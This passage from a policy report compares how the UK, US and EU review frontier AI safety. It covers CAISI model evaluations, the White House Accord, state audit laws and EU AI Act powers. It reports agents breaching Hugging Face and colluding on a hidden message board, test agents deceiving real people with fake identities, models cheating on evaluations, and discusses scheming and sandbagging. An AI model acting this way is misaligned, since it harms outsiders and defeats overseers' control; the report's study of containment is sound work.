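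Feakins and colleagues also offer their own safety argument, whose top claim is that the system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two dangers: a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. For each, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, had already proposed a broader framework that covers social as well as technical sources of harm. These structures would make it harder for a developer to overlook a whole stage of its work, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that reduced scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent in tests,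 and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. Whether 1 per cent is tolerable depends on what the model could do when it schemes, and it may well not be for a model that can take over a network.

If a government accepts their main point, its evaluation body needs a different kind of access. Four weeks with a finished model would be enough to repeat the tests in an inability case. To judge whether the developer made sound decisions during training, reviewers would need its training records and preferably a chance to object before training ended.

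## The United States: federal testing without approval, and private auditors

CAISSI, the American evaluation body, measures what models can do and gives the results to developers and federal agencies. It can't approve or block a model, and reviewing safety cases isn't among its listed tasks. Checking whether a company's safeguards work is increasingly a job for private auditors, under a voluntary accord of September 2026 and new state laws.

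### What the federal testers do, and for whom

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. When the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, the Commerce Department complained about "censorship and regulations" in its announcement, as CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported. But the institute had never had regulatory powers, and it continued to test models under its new name.

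Other parts of the mandate changed more. CAISI became what NIST (2025) calls the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research. NIST now also expects the centre to look for backdoors in adversaries' models and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its tests are meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as network attacks and biological and chemical weapons. When the centre was renamed CAISSI in 2026, the main change to this list was that "SI" replaced "AI".

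In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones to fit the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, including in classified settings. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI products that federal agencies may buy.

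The public sees little of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing test results. The centre has been more open about Chinese models. Between November 2025 and July 2026 it published assessments of four: Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3.

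### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Staff ran the open-weight model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to rule out mistakes in the set-up.

CAISI combined the results with a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. The chance *p* that a model solves a task is

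p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the test results and converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
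| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, these overall scores imply that Opus 4.6 would solve it about three-quarters of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months.

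CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it can't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did worst. It also included private tests, which DeepSeek's engineers could not have trained the model to pass. These are good reasons to trust CAISI's estimate over the company's. But outsiders can't inspect PortBench, one of the private tests, which CAISI built, and tests chosen in advance can still favour one kind of model.

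The eight-month gap also depends on how the subjects are weighted. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 at mathematics but trailed it badly at hacking. CAISI weighted all five subjects equally, although the three mathematics tests did little to separate the models, because every model in its results table scored at least 90 per cent on each of them.

The hacking score matters most for national security, but it is the least reliable score in the table. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest. AISI, which tested specific hacking skills, put the same model only about five months behind.

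### Danger or competitiveness?

The DeepSeek evaluation mainly measured competitiveness. Only one of the nine tests was about hacking, and none was about weapons or safeguards. CAISI also compared costs, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged most comparable. That comparison helps a business choose a supplier, but an official worried about crime would rather know how much it costs to reach a given level of hacking ability with any model.

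Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) looked at danger more directly. In one test, models tried to build attacks on a component of the Chrome browser, using 41 real flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 57 per cent. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show that they would help anyone make a weapon.

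The report separated hacking from general ability, which was an improvement. Overall, GLM-5.2 resembled a model released six months earlier, but at hacking it resembled one released only four months earlier. A network defender who planned around the overall figure would think the model's hacking ability was two months further behind than it was.

CAISI's comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. It tested the American models with the filters that their companies run around them, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without whatever filters Z.ai adds to its online service. This makes the comparison of the two countries' products unfair to Z.ai. The test also understates the danger of GLM-5.2, because a criminal who downloads the model can strip out its built-in refusals, and CAISI didn't test a version with those removed.

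One report can serve both trade and security officials if the testers keep the measurements separate. Trade officials need to compare products as customers use them, while security officials need to know what a determined attacker could do with each model. The section on Z.ai's revenue and stock market value is useful only to trade officials.

### Dean Ball's case for testing without regulation

In early 2025, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* for a strong federal testing capacity. Shortly before, a White House personnel office had suggested that agencies consider dismissing recently hired staff, which included almost everyone at the institute.

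Ball supported the institute because he considers measuring threats to physical safety an obvious job for government. He accepted that the seriousness of the threats was disputed, but pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just reported that their models were approaching dangerous thresholds in biology. Anyone who called the risks science fiction was implying that the companies were wrong or lying. The institute already had the specialists and the access to check the companies' claims. It also had no regulatory powers, which removed most of Ball's worries about a federal AI agency.

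Ball thought better measurement would also help ordinary businesses in the longer term. A hospital that wants software to update patient records may face rules that amount to "do a good job", because the regulator doesn't know how to describe a good job in measurable terms. The hospital responds with long compliance documents. Ball cited an estimate that such process rules add 5 to 17 per cent to the cost of corporate AI use in the European Union. If the institute published tools and guidance for building realistic tests, the hospital could check the software and the regulator could write a specific rule.

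A reader replied that the institute would be more likely to succeed with a narrower job, and that existing regulators should commission their own tests except in industries critical to national security. This seems right for a small centre. Its staff have no particular advantage in judging hospital paperwork, and doing so would leave them less time to study network attacks. But Ball did not expect the institute to write tests for every industry, and publishing general tools would take much less time.

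### When a result has no consequence

The main weakness of Ball's position is that a test result need not change anything if the testers can't stop a release, as Conjecture had pointed out in Britain. If CAISI found, three weeks before an American company's release, that the new model gave real help with a nerve agent, a voluntary agreement would not oblige the company to wait. NIST counts "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits of its agreements, and there have probably been some, but without published results outsiders can't tell how many or how large they were.

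The objection is much weaker for a model like GLM-5.2, because no American rule could recall its published weights. Officials can still repair networks and keep the model out of sensitive government systems without licensing anyone.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set a threshold for American models but attached almost no duty to it. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a classified benchmark measures a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme would leave gaps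 if major developers declined to join or if 30 days proved too short. The law firm Ropes & Gray was more positive, writing in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order builds "significant institutional architecture" despite being voluntary. Congress could later make the same review compulsory.

The government had other ways to intervene. About two weeks after Trump signed the order, the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced hacking abilities. The government can therefore act without formal rules, but developers can't know beforehand which result will bring which restriction, and the public can't check whether the government treats companies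 alike.

A body whose reports trigger no decision is also easy to neglect. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lasted days and the next a few months, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, and Congress had begun asking about the missing reports in August. If developers had needed those reports to release their models, they would have complained within weeks.

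CAISSI still helped to write federal guidance on incidents during training and testing that autumn, and on 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much models help their users. But guidance on methods doesn't show how dangerous a particular model is.

Critics also worried that the White House might soften unwelcome findings, because it had asked staff to report to it informally. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*. Both could happen, but publishing results on a fixed schedule would make interference easier to notice without reducing the centre's influence.

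### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In one page, the companies promised four layers of checks, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for network attacks and biological and chemical threats. They are also meant to stop models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways.
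- A team inside the company checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The auditor has no common standard to apply. The Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Those meetings carry some legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already brought competition lawsuits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

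The auditor's task is also narrower than reviewing a safety case. Suppose a company designs a filter to stop 90 per cent of requests for help with weapons, and the auditor finds that it stops 91 per cent. The company passes because the filter works as intended. The auditor does not decide whether the public should accept the remaining 9 per cent, which the board can decide for itself under the Accord.

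If an auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee is supposed to have it fixed. The Accord includes no penalty if the committee doesn't, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. The signatories accepted only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law. A board committee is still better than leaving the decision to the managers responsible for a launch date, since directors warned in writing will find it harder to claim they didn't know. But the directors are judging a risk to the public on behalf of a company that profits from the release.

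### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have independent auditors examine their safety practices every year from 2028. By contrast, a developer can leave the Accord without breaking any law.

The Illinois audits will come too late for models released in 2027, and they will be annual, while developers now release major models several times a year. An annual audit can show whether a company reliably tests its models, investigates warnings and follows its own procedures, but it can't replace a review of each model before release. And if auditors judge a company against its own safety policy, a company with a weaker policy will pass more easily.

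Crowell & Moring describes California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, as creating a process for validating AI auditors. An auditor's approval doesn't decide whether a model goes on sale. California's system would complement an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, which developers could otherwise meet by hiring an undemanding firm.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would address some of the same issues nationally, with requirements on risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. A single federal standard would spare developers from preparing different audits for different states. But it could also commit the whole country to a weak standard, so what the standard requires matters more than whether it is uniform.

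### Can private auditors do the job?

Private auditors have advantages over CAISI. They can hire without civil service pay limits, visit a company throughout the year and examine its procedures as well as its finished models. CAISI, with a budget of $10 million, could hardly do this for every developer. Auditors can also examine the safeguards that customers encounter, whereas CAISI often tests models with those safeguards removed.

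Private auditors will find it difficult to be independent, because the companies they audit will normally choose and pay them. There are also very few customers. If one firm audited all six signatories for equal fees, losing a single client would cost it a sixth of that income. It might therefore hesitate to report a finding that would delay a valuable product. California's validation process could help by excluding auditors with conflicts of interest, but an approved auditor would still want to be hired again. Fixed terms would reduce that pressure, as would having a public body assign auditors and collect the fees.

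The lack of settled methods makes the pressure worse, because AI auditors mostly can't appeal to detailed rules when a client objects to a finding, as accountants can. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents operate in the real world. Checking whether an agent booked the right flight, for example, doesn't show what it did wrong along the way.

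The auditor also needs a rule for interpreting results, as a test that CAISSI developed with the company Scale AI shows. The test, DualChem, consists of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that when Scale ran it on about 30 models, they answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use. An auditor could record this as a failure of safeguards or as reasonable help for chemists. Unless somebody has decided beforehand which questions a model should refuse, a client can always argue that the answers were reasonable help.

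Auditors also lack the classified knowledge of attack methods available to government reviewers. Under the June order, the NSA can share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't mention auditors. A developer might therefore know that its model had crossed a secret threshold without its auditor knowing.

The government could give security clearances to a few auditors, but that would shrink an already small market and make those firms dependent on the agencies that clear them. It would be better for CAISI to run the classified tests itself and tell the auditor which safeguards had failed, without revealing the secret attack methods. The auditor would have to take that part of the evidence on trust, but could then check whether the company had fixed the problem. Developers would have to let CAISI test the model with its safeguards on as well as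 off and send the results to the auditor.

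## The European Union: a written safety report and a power to act

European law comes closer than British or American practice to requiring a safety case. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks from those models. Those that sign the EU's code of practice also send the European AI Office a written justification for releasing each model. The European Commission can act against a developer that breaks the rules, but developers don't need its approval before releasing a model to the public.

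### What the developer has to do

The strictest duties in the AI Act apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough that their misuse or failure could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

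The Act doesn't specify a method, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write one. In July 2025 it published their work as the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55, as reproduced on the website of the law firm activeMind.legal, requires developers that don't follow the Code or an equivalent European standard to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

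A signatory starts by identifying its model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to privacy or critical infrastructure, and write scenarios of how each could cause harm.

The developer then sets criteria for acceptable risk. For the four compulsory risks, these are measurable thresholds, which the Code calls tiers. The tiers are based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The developer must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

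The next step is testing. The elicitation must be at least as good as both the state of the art and what the attackers in the scenarios could manage. The Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most risks. The developer then uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, though a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

The developer's safeguards must withstand attempts to break them. The developer must also protect the model's weights from thieves, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has fixed the problem and repeated the assessment.

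Finally, the developer explains its decision in a model report, which the AI Office must receive by the day the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it files the main justification at once. It must update the report when something seriously undermines that justification. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due within a month.

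### The model report and the safety case

| | Safety case | Model report |
|---|---|---|
| What it must argue | A system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting | Each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable under the developer's own criteria |
| Form of the argument | Sub-claims, each linked to evidence | A "detailed justification" with no set structure |
| Evidence | Whatever the sub-claims need | All relevant test results and methods, sample runs, and the safeguards with their limits |
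| What could overturn it | Defeaters that the writer and reviewers look for | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |
| Outside evaluators | Advisable, to challenge the argument | Compulsory for testing, with two exceptions |
| Who reviews and decides | A reviewer, then whoever has authority over the release | The AI Office can review it, but the developer decides |

The last row shows the most important difference. Unlike a nuclear operator, an AI developer doesn't have to wait for a regulator to accept its argument, and can release its model the day it files the report. The Code does try to separate responsibilities inside the company, by recommending that a board committee oversee the risk and that a senior executive who doesn't also run research or products monitor it. The White House Accord also relies on a board committee, but its signatories don't have to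 give a regulator a written justification.

The looser form of argument matters less than it might seem, because a developer could still organise its justification as a full safety case. The AI Office could encourage this by asking how each test result supports the conclusion. Without such questions, a company can submit hundreds of pages of results with only a short assertion that the risk is acceptable.

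The Code requires more evidence than a sketch of a safety case does. For every relevant test, the developer must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model was given and what it did, along with any others that materially affect the understanding of the risk. Five examples are enough to show what the test looked like but not to find rare behaviour. If a model deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging) in 2 per cent of its runs, five random runs have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one such run (1 − 0.98⁵). With 150 random runs, the chance is about 95 per cent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so when checking for sandbagging.

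Outside evaluators must test the model before release unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception saves scarce testers from repeating work, but a model that was on the market before the Code can serve as the earlier model even if no outsider tested it. The Code also lets developers disregard small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk. A company could perhaps release several slightly stronger models, comparing each with the one before, until the latest was much stronger than any model outsiders had tested. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring a comparison with the last model that outsiders tested.

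After release, the developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless it again shows that the model is similarly safe or safer. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This partly makes up for the AI Office seeing the report so late, since outsiders can publish a flaw that the report missed.

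### The Commission's powers

The developer must notify the Commission, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* confirms, but notification isn't an application for permission. The Commission's powers to intervene have been in force since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission publishes the main provisions online as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

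- Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the Board, which represents the member states.
- Article 93 lets the Commission request better compliance with the general duties on matters such as documentation, further safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model.
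- Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two limits on fines are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Requests from the Commission have force because a company can be fined for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, as well as for giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

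Under Article 93, the Commission can request further safeguards against a systemic risk only where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or recalling a model doesn't mention an evaluation, but the measure must still be necessary and appropriate, and a company would probably contest a recall based only on its paperwork. If a developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that commitment binding without testing the model.

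The Commission can insist on far more access for an evaluation than AISI or CAISSI can. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this can include the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so it can't watch the tests.

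The same regulation contains the nearest thing to a veto. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must first make an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, so danger alone isn't enough. It also needs to know about the problem in time, which is hard when the model report may arrive on release day.

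### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission first requested information within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

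The AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about some AI systems, but under Article 91, which covers models, the developer "shall supply" the information. The question about outside evaluations was a sensible place to start, because it takes little effort to ask and the answers quickly show who has relied on the exceptions.

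In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported, citing the German news site Heise, that the Commission had sent formal requests to several companies after AI agents exceeded their permitted limits. Some OpenAI models had apparently used websites or communication channels that internal rules prohibited. The article doesn't make clear whether these were the August requests or a further round. The Commission also said that it was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this work.

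The Commission can get outside help with testing by recruiting experts through an open call, using ordinary public procurement or appointing members of its Scientific Panel directly. The panel has 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote on 2 December that supervision had been very cooperative before August. He took the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

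### Can the AI Office challenge a report without its own testers?

Reviewers can learn a lot by reading the reports. They can notice, for instance, that a developer's justification doesn't cover a tool it has since added to the product. They can also compare reports, since the AI Office receives them from competing companies. If one developer gave its model a tenth of the computing time that the others did, a reviewer could ask why under Article 91, and the company would risk a fine for a misleading answer.

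But a reader can't discover an ability that the developer's testers failed to draw out. An honest report of GPT-4 Turbo's low initial score on memory errors would not have shown a reviewer what another team achieved with better tools. Someone has to rerun the most important tests with better methods, and under Article 93 the Commission may need those results before it can request more safeguards.

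Outside experts can do much of this work, but their independence is a problem because the field is small and the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must take into account any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Even if the Commission finds independent experts, its own staff must decide what to test and judge whether the experts tested it well.

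The experts who led the drafting of the Code thought in July 2025 that the AI Office was too small for this. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with higher pay and faster recruitment on AISI's model. They also complained that following the frontier was "nobody's job", because staff constantly had urgent deadlines, and asked for a dedicated foresight unit. An office that only reads reports would learn about new dangers mainly from the companies it supervises.

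They also worried that too many models would be covered. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but expected the computing threshold to cover hundreds of models within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or makes exemptions easier to get, reviewers could spend much of their time on models well behind the frontier.

### Better evidence or more paperwork?

Industry objected that the draft Code was too prescriptive. One submission argued that outside assessment should be voluntary because the Act allows either internal or external testing. It also asked the drafters to simplify the Code and remove detailed credentials for testers. The final text keeps outside testing as the rule but treats the credentials only as indications of expertise. That seems a reasonable compromise, because an outside test can reveal that the company's own testers stopped too early,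 and a doctorate doesn't show that somebody can break into a network.

CSET takes a more favourable view, describing the chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. For the largest companies, though, some of the work is rewriting existing policies for a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had already written.

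The Code should still improve the evidence, because it requires information that a company might prefer to leave out. The developer has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability, so a company that wants to avoid learning how dangerous its model is can't comply with just a quick test on bare prompts. The developer also has to describe the limits of its safeguards and state what would make its justification fail.

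It is harder to establish whether companies' tests have improved. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reported methods with the Code's standard nine months before enforcement began, which gives researchers a baseline. Repeating this comparison would help, but developers send their full model reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Any effect on older models will also take longer to appear. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

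The AI Office could publish an annual comparison of safety reports without revealing trade secrets or attack methods. It could count how many reports included outside tests, how long the testers had, and how often the Office's questions led a developer to run a new test or change a safeguard. The last figure would be the most useful, because a company can lengthen its report without learning anything new about its model.

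## Moving the safety argument to training runs after the 2026 incidents

A European model report may reach regulators only on the day a model goes on sale. In July 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders well before that point, during tests by OpenAI and AISI. Companies and governments had mostly asked whether a model was safe to deploy, but after the attacks they also had to ask whether it was safe to train and test.

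The idea of making a safety argument for training runs wasn't new. Conjecture had complained in 2023 about testing only finished models. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted training as part of development. Before the incidents, OpenAI's practice was narrower. The risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* covered externally deployed models, and it covered internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

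### Two tests that reached outsiders

OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, both with reduced refusals, could carry out network attacks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that OpenAI also left out the classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous activity in the public product, because it wanted to measure maximum capability. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In an August review, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

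The agents had been cooperating for months through a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

AISI's own incident came less than two weeks after the breach. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff were comparing an old cyber range with a new one by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. They had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code accepted into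 a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nine of those ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model (21 per cent), and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (3 per cent). These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also can't be sure when the agent was treating real people as part of a fictional test.

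The set-up was partly to blame. In some runs the instructions wrongly implied that the agent could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people outside the test. But in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had the information they needed to solve the task properly, so clearer instructions would not have been enough to prevent all the misbehaviour.

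Even a perfect safety case for the public versions of these models would not have covered either test, because it would have relied on filters that the testers had switched off.

### A safety argument for the test itself

A good capability test deliberately creates dangerous conditions. Testers remove the safeguards, supply attack tools, set a hard task and let the model keep trying. If the model is capable enough and goes beyond its instructions, it can carry out a real attack of the kind the test was meant to measure. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes the Hugging Face breach as an early case in which dangerous capabilities and loss of control multiplied each other's risk.

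The tester therefore needs a safety argument of its own. Its top claim could be that this test, with these models and this network access, won't harm anyone outside. To support that claim in July, AISI would have had to show that agents could reach only the sites they needed, that someone or something would stop an attack in progress, and that the agents could solve the task as intended. It couldn't have shown any of these. Its security team noticed the problem through general monitoring of its systems, after the agents had acted.

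AISI had some warning. In 2025 it wrote in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that more capable models are harder to evaluate safely. On 21 July 2026, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats to solve a simulated attack could be expected to look outside the simulation. AISI has since acknowledged that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

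It stopped the related tests within about an hour of the alert and then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming, it promised to make three changes:

- Staff must justify giving agents internet access, and finer controls limit what the agents can reach.
- Monitoring built for the purpose watches each test as it runs, and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Designers assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, limit the possible damage in advance and check that the intended solution works.

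In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), AISI announced that it had made these changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most evaluation activity that week. It called this the first phase of the work.

The pause was a problem because OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September while AISI's riskiest cyber tests were on hold. If the law had required those tests before release, one accident at AISI could have delayed every developer. A government that wants compulsory testing would need a second qualified tester or a rule for what happens when the first one has to stop.

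Repeating a test more times gives more precise results but also makes an attack on an outsider more likely. If one run in 1,000 leads to such an attack, a series of 122 runs has about an 11 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999¹²²). To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, testers would need to reduce the risk to about one in 12,000 per run. A body that runs a long series of tests therefore needs better containment than one that runs a quick check.

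Cutting off internet access is the obvious precaution, but it can make a test less realistic. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the private model-testing company Irregular, argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. It also traces most of the problems it found to faults in those controls. Testers could supply the tools agents need from an internal copy, or allow access to only a short list of sites. Tests that still need open access should run only if they are likely to produce knowledge that justifies the extra risk, and many will not meet that standard.

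AISI has also measured this behaviour without exposing real people, by giving models simulated outside targets in a test published on 28 September. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on these targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models may have recognised the simulation, but starting with simulated targets is much better than starting on the live internet.

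### Why training needs an argument too

Training can now cause the same kind of accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, software scores the result, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. For an agent, one attempt may involve running programs and using a network for hours. A containment flaw is more serious in training than in a test because, if an agent gets a high score by exploiting the flaw, training makes it more likely to do so again.

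The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If a training run included a million attempts, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an outsider, the chance of at least one breach would be about 63 per cent. Those figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer can't rely on a few hundred trouble-free trial runs.

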